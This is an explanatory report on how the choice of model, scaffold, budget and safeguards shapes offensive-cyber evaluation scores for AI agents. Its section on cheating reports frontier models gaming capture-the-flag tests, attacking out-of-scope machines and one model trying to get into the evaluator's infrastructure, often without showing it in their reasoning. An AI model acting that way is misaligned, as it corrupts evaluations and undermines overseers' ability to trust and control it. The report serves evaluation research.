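# Which AI model to test when measuring offensive cyber capability

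## Offensive-cyber tests and the model's part in them

Offensive-cyber evaluations test how well AI systems can attack computers by finding weaknesses in software, writing programs that exploit them, and moving through a network towards a target. AI developers publish results from such tests when they release models, government institutes run their own, and academic groups build many of the public task sets. Each result shows how one model performed under one set of conditions. Readers often want to know something broader, such as whether AI can now break into a company's network. How useful a score is for answering such questions depends a good deal on which model the evaluators chose.

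The models tested are language models, programs that have learned patterns from very large amounts of text and that generate text in response to text. They process text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. A language model alone can describe an attack or write code for one, but it cannot run anything. Evaluators therefore turn it into an agent that repeatedly issues a command, receives the result and continues. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory, prompts and a working procedure. The model under test is the specific version of a language model whose performance the evaluation records.

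### One attempt, from prompt to flag

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string, called the flag. People have competed at these puzzles since 1993. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the HKCert competition whose target is a small website with a login page and one-time passwords.

Before the attempt starts, the evaluators set up two isolated systems. The agent's workstation runs Linux with standard security tools and holds a copy of the website's source code with a dummy flag. A separate server runs the live website and holds the real flag. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal, gives the website's address and lists the files. The model replies with some reasoning and one command, such as one to display a file. The scaffold picks out the command, runs it and returns the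 output. In this design, the model receives only the original prompt and the last three exchanges each time it replies. Zhang and colleagues call the parts of the cycle act, execute and update.

In a successful attempt, the model reads the source files and finds a username and password exposed in one file and a faulty comparison in the one-time-password check in another. It writes a request that exploits both, the scaffold sends the request to the live site, and the site's response contains the flag. The model submits the flag, and a checking program compares it with the stored answer. The attempt scores 1 if they match, and 0 if the submitted string is wrong or the model uses up its permitted rounds without finding the flag.

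A model can make a lot of progress on a task and still score 0, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions that earn partial credit. In one guided run on this task, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly. It named the wrong file as the location of the faulty check but still produced the flag.

The model produces text. The evaluators choose the tools, the length of the memory and the rule for stopping, so the score measures the model and its scaffold together.

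### Kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of questions. WMDP, a question set that subject experts wrote as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, has 1,987 multiple-choice items on cybersecurity, according to *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024). Evaluators can run and mark such a set quickly, but a model that knows what a technique is may still fail to carry it out. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date), makes this distinction in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* and focuses on practical skill over knowledge. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for CTFs in *NYU CTF Bench*, since CTFs require a model to carry out a procedure with many steps and a program can mark the result.

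Much of the published research uses one of three CTF suites. InterCode-CTF, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, in six categories including cryptography and web security. Shao and colleagues checked by hand that each was still solvable. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and measures each task's difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some evaluators also use human time to express a model's ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate.

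But CTFs are idealised, because somebody designed each puzzle to have a solution and the solver knows that. Other tests use vulnerabilities that occurred in real software. The largest, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main setting, the agent receives a written description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair, and has to construct an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs that input on the software from before and after the repair. The attempt succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes. *CyberGym* cites an earlier estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

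This check is easy to run, but it can pass an input that triggers the wrong defect, because the repaired version may include fixes for several. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). They also examined a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of tasks on the usual check but only 78.8% when the input had to trigger the intended defect. The second figure is an estimate, because another language model helped make those judgements and Ding and Wu say they still need independent validation. Even so, a gap of six or seven points is as large as many of the differences people look for when they compare models.

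*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is smaller and covers web applications. It takes 40 critical-severity entries from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive or logging in as its administrator, and a grading program on the target checks whether it did. The agent receives a short public description of the vulnerability in the one-day setting but has to find the weakness without help in the zero-day setting.

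CVE-Bench has also changed since its release. Auditors later found problems with its checks, which version 2.0 fixed. Version 2.1.0 then replaced one of the success criteria. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tests self-improving agents, uses version 2.1.0 for this reason. It also lists a 90% score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but that score is on version 1.0, so comparing it with a score on the later version requires a caveat.

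Reproducing a known flaw is only one part of security work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach by having the agent find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and then write the repair. It has 920 instances, and the median project contains more than 600,000 lines of code.

The longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it built a range named "The Last Ones" because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as a simulated corporate network with 4 subnets and about 20 hosts. The agent must complete a 32-step attack that ends with extracting sensitive data from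 a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a run that stalls partway can still be scored.

Ranges come closer to a real intrusion than any of the other tests here, but AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent in these ranges therefore doesn't need to avoid detection.

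### Turning attempts into a score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators deal with this by running each task several times and reporting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

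where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and n is at least as large as k. The fraction is easy to interpret. Of all the groups of k runs that one could pick from the n, it is the share that contains only failures.

Suppose that a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. For k = 1, 9 of the 12 runs are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For k = 5, 126 of the 792 possible groups of five runs contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this estimate, shows that computing pass@k directly from the failure rate is biased and gives too low a result on average. In this example, that method gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The score for a whole suite is the average over its tasks.

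The same set of runs can therefore produce a headline figure of 25% or 84%, and which matters more depends on the attack. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that someone analysing a program on their own machine can retry as often as they like, while a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Five attempts are realistic for analysing the program but perhaps not for attacking the login page.

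### What evaluators settle before a run

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during its training. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed-weight model is available only through its developer's service.

This difference matters mostly because of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with attacks. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and limiting access. A developer can apply all of these to a closed model. With an open-weight model, as AISI notes, the developer loses control of monitoring and access once the weights are public, and anyone who has the weights can often undo the refusal training easily. For testing, some developers also prepare a helpful-only model, a version trained or adjusted not to refuse.

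Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving the prompt or the tools. *Best Practice* (2026) is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It warns that weak elicitation leaves abilities hidden, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test items makes a model look better than it is.

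A token budget is the most text the model may read and write in one attempt, and a larger budget often raises the score. Budgets vary widely. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks and 100 million per run on The Last Ones, where a full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85.

An evaluator must decide at least six things before sending the first prompt. The study by Wei and colleagues provides an example of each.

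| Choice | What the evaluator decides | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model to test | Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, an open-weight model |
| Version | Which release or variant, and with which safeguards | The "Instruct" variant |
| Further training | Whether to train the model more before the test | None at the start; in one experiment, training on the model's own successful attempts |
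| Scaffold | Which tools, prompts and procedure to provide | The NYU CTF agent, without the tool that let it give up |
| Budget | How many rounds, tokens and attempts to allow | By default 20 rounds per attempt and 12 attempts per task |
| Tasks | Which test to use, and which items to leave out | 90 solvable InterCode-CTF tasks, with 36 of them held back for testing; also NYU CTF Bench and Cybench |

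Further training can go well beyond this example. In malicious fine-tuning, evaluators imitate an attacker who trains a model to be as dangerous as possible. Many evaluators also run a comparison model on the same tasks, because a score of 40% means little to a reader who does not know how other models score.

### Three questions for one score

The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to state why they are testing before they start, and the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise puts objectives before running tests and reporting results. People use offensive-cyber scores to answer three questions, and the same score can be a good answer to one and a poor answer to another.

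To learn what a product does for a user, the evaluator should test the version that customers get, with its safeguards on and at ordinary settings. If the model refuses, the refusal is a valid result.

A refusal is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't get help from a model, since the attacker may find a way around it, or may remove it altogether if the weights are open. To measure what an attacker could get, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse, serious elicitation, and a budget that a determined attacker could afford. The evaluator may also need to train the model further.

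Evaluators can only find out what AI systems in general can do by testing particular models. They need to test the strongest models available at the time, because a weaker model's failure leaves open whether a stronger one would succeed. If an evaluator gives one model's score as the answer, that score becomes the capability baseline, the level of performance that represents what AI systems can do and against which others will judge risk or later change.

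## What a test of one model can prove

People use "capability baseline" to mean three things. A floor is the claim that AI systems can do at least this much, a ceiling is the claim that they can do no more, and a reference point is only a result to compare others with. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of attack tasks. As a floor, the score means that some AI system can solve at least 40% of them. As a ceiling, it means defenders need not prepare for anything better. As a reference point, it lets an evaluator say that a new model that solves 55% of the same tasks under the same conditions is 15 percentage points ahead.

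A weak model's test result is still a true floor on offensive cyber capability, but a lower one than a stronger model could set. It is false as a ceiling, because stronger models can do more. Used as a reference point, it makes a new model look like a bigger advance than it is, because attackers already had a better model than the one tested.

The last of these errors could soon affect how assessors rate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft rating scale, proposed by Anthropic, that runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. An assessor who used an old public model for that comparison would rate some jailbreaks too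 high.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model completes a task, that proves it can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats such results as conclusive lower bounds on capability, but these bounds are narrow. A model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which differ from test questions.

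A failure is much weaker evidence. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of memory errors. Google's Project Naptime then built a new scaffold around the same model. With the scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had treated 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its single-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

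How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how good the evaluators are at getting a success when one is possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the reasoning carries over to attack tasks. Let q₁ be the probability that the evaluators' procedure records a success with a model that has the ability, and q₀ the probability that it records one with a model that lacks it. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by the factor

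[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

When a program checks for a hidden flag, q₀ is roughly zero. In that case, one failed campaign by a skilled team with q₁ = 0.9 cuts the odds that the model has the capability by 90%. One failure by a hurried team with q₁ = 0.1 cuts them by only 10%. Ten such failures still leave the odds at about a third of their original value, and only if the failures are independent. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has run only one trial.

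To estimate q₁, evaluators have to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. This is a serious omission, because without the rate a reader can't tell whether a failure came from the skilled team or the hurried one.

Small samples also limit what a test can prove. If a model fails all ten of its runs on a cyber range, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%, even for that exact model and scaffold.

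### When a failure can serve as a ceiling

To assess misuse by people, evaluators only need to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers they are worried about could, not everything it could ever do. If evaluators who meet that standard can't get the model to do a dangerous task, the attackers probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think that current evaluations very likely fall short of the standard. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task, but attackers can do the same once the model's weights are public or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but doubt that they can match states.

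*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show. The developer starts with a specific route to harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for that attack and sets a pass mark at the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the non-expert stays below the mark even with the model's help, the developer can argue that the model doesn't make this attacker dangerous.

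That conclusion depends on tasks that predict real attacks, a pass mark set at the right level, and elicitation thorough enough for the attacker in question. Limited elicitation may be enough for a novice, but for a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should ideally continue until no known method is likely to bring a large gain. Goemans and colleagues admit that even this could fall short, since a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train a model on. They therefore propose setting the pass mark conservatively.

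The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to scale its elicitation resources to those of the relevant attackers. The paper gives the developer 75% on this point, partly because the developer's framework doesn't include its assumptions about attackers' resources. Without those assumptions, outsiders can't check whether the developer kept its promise.

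### The score as a function

Once the tasks are fixed, the score still depends on the evaluator's other choices:

score = f(model, version, training, scaffold, budget)

Call one combination of the five a system, x, and call the tested system x₀. An attacker can use some set of systems, A. The capability that matters for risk is the best result in that set:

C(A) = max f(x), over all x in A

If the attacker can use the tested system, its true success rate can't be higher than that of the best system available to the attacker, so the score is a floor for what the attacker can do. The two rates are equal only if the evaluators tested the best available system. If the attacker can't use the tested system, as when a developer tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off, the score can be higher than anything the attacker could achieve. It is still a floor for what AI can do, but not for what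 this attacker can do.

The set A differs between attackers and can change quickly. Riegler and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted preview of a model with strong offensive skills, with no plan for a general release. In June, a US export-control directive led the company to switch off two of its models for all customers, and the government lifted the directive less than three weeks later. For an attacker who relied on those two models, C(A) may have fallen and risen again within a month.

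Evaluators can estimate C(A) by testing many systems and taking the best score. They should then retest the top-scoring system, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a model as released, and it scores 20%. A version without refusals scores 30%, and the same version with a larger token budget scores 45%. The strongest model the attacker can use scores 70% with the same budget and no refusals. The released model's score is therefore 50 points below what the attacker could achieve. Removing refusals added 10 of those points, the larger token budget added 15 and the stronger model added 25, but these amounts could differ if the changes were made in another order.

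To check that, the evaluator tests the other combinations as well:

| | Refusals, small budget | No refusals, small budget | Refusals, large budget | No refusals, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Strongest accessible model | 25% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

Suppose the evaluator switches to the stronger model first, then removes the refusals, and then raises the token budget. The score rises from 20% to 25%, then 50%, then 70%, so the model accounts for 5 points, refusals for 25 and the token budget for 20. The starting and final scores are the same as before, but the share attributed to each change is different.

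This happens because the effect of each change depends on the others. A strong model's skill can't raise its score on tasks it refuses, and extra tokens help little once a model has refused. Averaging over all six orders attributes about 24 points to refusals, 14 to the model and 12 to tokens. That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it requires all eight scores, which evaluators rarely have.

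A more practical danger of testing each change separately is underestimating their combined effect. From the starting point of 20%, removing refusals adds 10 percentage points, a larger budget adds 5 and a stronger model adds 5. An evaluator who added these up would predict 40% for the attacker's system, but the true figure is 70%.

### The understatement argument

The case that tests of a fixed model understate the danger has five premises:

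1. The score describes one system.
2. Attackers can use other systems.
3. At least one of those would score higher on the tasks that matter.
4. Readers take the score as a statement of what attackers can do.
5. Nothing has inflated the score by enough to cancel the difference.

If all five hold, readers will underestimate what attackers can do.

The first premise is true by definition, and it matters because scores vary widely across systems. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a study in which publicly ranked scaffolds running the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks. These were not specifically attack tasks, but the Naptime result shows a similar spread on software flaws.

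Whether the second premise holds depends on the attacker. Somebody with little skill and a chat subscription may have access only to the released version, in which case that is the right one to test. A group that can run open-weight models on its own machines has many more options.

The third premise is the most likely to fail. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. So a lightly elicited model probably has a lot of room for improvement. But there may be very little room left if evaluators have already tested the strongest accessible model without refusals and with a generous budget. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that future models may depend less on scaffolds, which would shrink this part of the gap.

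Evaluators can do something about the fourth premise, which is about readers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes a similar point about GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Later improvements in scaffolds are hard to rule out, so a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous has to show a large margin of safety.

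This is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide how large the margin should be. A policymaker who saw the 5% for GPT-4 Turbo and tripled it would have planned for 15%, but the next scaffold reached 71%. Choosing a margin requires an estimate of C(A), which the test failed to provide. Riegler and colleagues ask developers to publish the elicitation conditions along with the lower bound, so that readers can at least see what nobody has tried.

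The argument is therefore strongest when someone offers low scores from weak settings as reassurance. It has little force against a score of 95%, which can rise by at most five points.

### Cheating can push scores up

The fifth premise needs evidence of its own, because some errors make a model look better than it is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, directly studies one such error. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. The models worked on capture-the-flag tasks, each with rules about what they could attack, and nobody prompted them to cheat.

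A separate language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and marked any attempt to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. It may still have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports them by model:

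| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

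These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show that scores were 8 to 14 points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. Evaluators who skip that review are more likely to miss successful cheating. Allowing several runs per task also makes a cheating attempt more likely. If each run had an independent 14.1% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one in five runs would be about 53%. In practice, cheating attempts probably cluster on certain tasks, which would make the figure lower.

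Asking a model about its cheating afterwards is not a good substitute for review, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning would also miss many cases. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so evaluators can't correct for cheating with a standard discount. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

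Other evaluators have found cheating that did affect results. AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own logs that models had looked up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag tasks and had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after two fixes closed loopholes in the benchmark. Evaluators' own mistakes can also distort results. Riegler and colleagues once got a perfect score because their software had read the answers from comments in the test program.

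Preventing cheating can conflict with eliciting a model's full capability. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute gives models open internet access in its cyber tests and disables some safety filters. Internet access makes the tests more realistic, since real attackers have it too, but it also lets models find published solutions. Evaluators can keep internet access if they use unpublished tasks and check the transcripts for cheating.

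These problems don't defeat the understatement argument, but they mean that only a valid success establishes a floor. A score can be too high for the tested system and still too low for the attacker's. In the invented example, if cheating raised the score from 20% to 28%, a defender who planned for 28% would still be 42 points short of the attacker's 70%.

### Easier networks, and risk beyond capability

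Cyber ranges often lack active defenders, so a model that completes an attack in one may fail against a company with a competent security team. This is a good reason not to treat a range score as a success rate against real organisations, but it doesn't justify testing a weaker model. That would add a second error in the opposite direction, and because the size of both errors is unknown, there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Evaluators could fix the problem by adding defenders to the range. They could also use real systems, as AISI did when it had models look for misconfigurations in its own cloud environment.

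One advantage of an easy test is that a failure can be reassuring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes may not be dangerous. If the test is easier than the real attack, a model that can't do the test can't do the attack. Barnett and Thiergart raise a separate concern, that the model may be able to do the test but the evaluators didn't get it to. A failure is therefore reassuring only if the test is easier than the attack and the elicitation was good.

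*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes the broader objection that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

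Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example is the use of chat assistants for help with individual steps of an attack. They wrote 100 realistic requests and sent them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without cutting costs dramatically and the user still needed technical knowledge. They also note that the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Writing the emails may never have been what limited phishers.

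Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that a capability score is not a risk estimate. But a risk estimate needs a capability score as an input, and a score that is too low will distort the estimate. They say they might become concerned if an open-weight model without safety training did much better on their test. Their framework is still useful, but their verdict of moderate risk applies to three models that were current in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

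They also consider the reply that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test broadly to get early warning. They agree that any risk framework will miss things, but say that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. Their recommendation to measure how well attackers do without AI and with the tools they already have is useful whether evaluators test broadly or set priorities, because these baselines show what a model adds.

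### When to hold the model fixed

The understatement argument concerns claims about what attackers can do. Many studies instead test whether one scaffold is better than another, whether one set of tasks is harder, or whether a defence works. A fixed model is the right choice for these studies, because if a researcher changed the model and the scaffold together, nobody could tell which had changed the score. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise recommends constant settings for testing the effect of a prompt, and the best elicitation for learning what a model can do. It recommends keeping the scoring constant in both cases.

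Testing with a fixed model can show how much of a result comes from the scaffold, as in a small case study by Riegler and colleagues. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and used a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to look for them. With a full scaffold that included hand-written search patterns and test inputs, the system found all nine. They then removed the handmade parts and kept the same model and program. The model now pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws. Almost all of the original success therefore came from the scaffold, not the model.

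Riegler and colleagues had tuned the scaffold on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. The useful result is the gap between the two conditions, and finding it did not require a stronger model.

But the gap may differ for another model. In the invented table, once refusals are gone, a larger budget adds 15 points to the original model's score and 20 to the stronger model's. Likewise, a scaffold may help a weak model a lot but add almost nothing to a strong one that can manage the steps alone, or only the strong model may be able to use it. Riegler and colleagues say they can't tell whether a larger model would have closed the gap without the scaffold, because they never varied the model's size. They suggest varying it next while keeping the scaffold fixed.

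## How results change with the strength of the model

Evaluators rarely consider every existing model when choosing which to test. Developers test their own models, government institutes test those they can access and expect to be the most capable, and academics test those they can pay for. Each of these practices leaves out strong models. In some of the tests below, omitting a single model would have changed the highest measured success rate from nearly 100% to zero.

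### How evaluators pick models

A developer tests its own models because it has to decide how to release them. OpenAI compares each new model with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which is below Critical. Before releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the new model had reached the Critical threshold. A developer's own new model is the right one to test for this decision, but testing it doesn't show whether a competitor's model is stronger.

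Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and OpenAI provided materials that included a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. An evaluator in this position can test a model early and thoroughly, but can't compare it with another developer's unreleased model unless that developer agrees.

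Academic papers are more likely to state a selection rule. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refuse to attack critical infrastructure. They call it "infeasible" to evaluate all available systems comprehensively, so they took each company's most recent and capable model, or two where a company had several strong ones. All eight models come from US companies, because the tasks target American infrastructure and Jones and colleagues did not want to settle how a foreign model should behave towards US systems. That limit is reasonable for a study of refusals but would be a poor one for a study of what attackers can do, since an attacker can use a Chinese model.

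Cost affects which models many other papers test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026) tested six models "among the strongest available at evaluation time", three of them from Chinese developers, and counted any attempt that went over $3 as a failure. Even with that cap, one attempt by each model at all 240 challenges could cost up to $4,320. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) left OpenAI's o1-preview out of its repeated attempts because of the expense, so o1-preview had fewer chances than the other three models. *CTFusion* (May 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were all well behind the frontier by then.

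Some researchers test a wide range of models. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) covers 22 models from seven providers, including large and small variants, on 23 Cybench tasks. A list that long is less likely to miss the strongest model, but each model had only one run per task under each of three prompts, so close rankings are unreliable. The paper leaves out one set of runs by Grok 4.20 because the agent ended most tasks without taking any action. Counting those runs as failures would have made the model look unskilled when it had not attempted most of the tasks.

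Some studies test only open-weight models. *KaliBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can turn a request into the correct command for a security tool, covers models from 8 billion to 753 billion parameters. Such tests help show what someone could run on their own machines, but low scores would not rule out better performance by closed models.

### GPT-4 and nine models that scored zero

An early and often-repeated result shows how much a study's findings can depend on one of the models tested. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 real vulnerabilities that were public but that many systems had not yet repaired. Each model received the public description of each flaw and ran in the same simple agent, which was 91 lines of code and had a terminal, a browser, web search, file editing and a code interpreter.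 Fang and colleagues checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) within five attempts (pass@5), though only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models, exploited none. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, so that the agent also had to find the flaw, GPT-4 exploited only one vulnerability (7%) at pass@5. They did not run this test on the other models, which had already failed the easier one.

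Without GPT-4, every model tested would have scored zero on the same vulnerabilities, with the same tools and number of attempts. A reader could have concluded that language models were unable to exploit real vulnerabilities, which was already false when the paper was published.

The nine models that scored zero were tested on only 15 vulnerabilities, so the 95% upper limit on each one's true success rate is still about 18%. A weak model can also fail before it gets to use the skill the evaluator wants to measure. Fang and colleagues observed that the failing models seemed much worse at using tools, so their scores may be a poor measure of how well they understood the flaws. Two years later, Jones and colleagues similarly attributed most failures by the two weakest models in their study to malformed commands and stopping too early, not to missing security knowledge.

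The study left out several strong models of the time and tested none from Anthropic or Google. Fang and colleagues reused the models from their earlier study, which had picked them for ranking high in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. These votes are an indirect guide to how well a model can operate a terminal. Later in 2024, Shao and colleagues tested five models on NYU CTF Bench, including Anthropic's Claude 3. Claude 3 performed strongly in some categories, but GPT-4 was best overall, and the two open-source models again solved nothing. So GPT-4's lead was probably real, but the contrast between 87% and 0% is partly due to the missing models.

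Later summaries tend to leave out which open-source models Fang and colleagues tested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the comparison as 87% for GPT-4 against 0% for GPT-3.5 and "open-source models". A reader could take that as a finding about open-source models in general, but the study tested eight, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

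### Separating the model from its tools

Fang and colleagues changed the model and kept most of the agent fixed. To compare the effects of the model and its tools, researchers have to vary both. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, a paper from April 2026, does so with ten frontier models from seven providers on all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench. It uses a factorial design, in which researchers test combinations of settings to estimate the effect of each one.

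Running the agent in Kali Linux, a security-testing system with more than 100 tools already installed, instead of Ubuntu, a general-purpose system, raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest solve rate of the ten models. The paper identifies the tool environment and the choice of model as the two main influences on performance.

gentic.news reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks and that the next release, GPT-5.5, scored 71.4%, a gap of 19 points. The 9.5-point gain from tools was measured on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one new release can raise scores about twice as much as a full set of tools. The gain from tools is still large enough to reverse many rankings. An evaluator who tests the strongest model without added tools might report a lower score than one who tests the second-best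 model with a full set.

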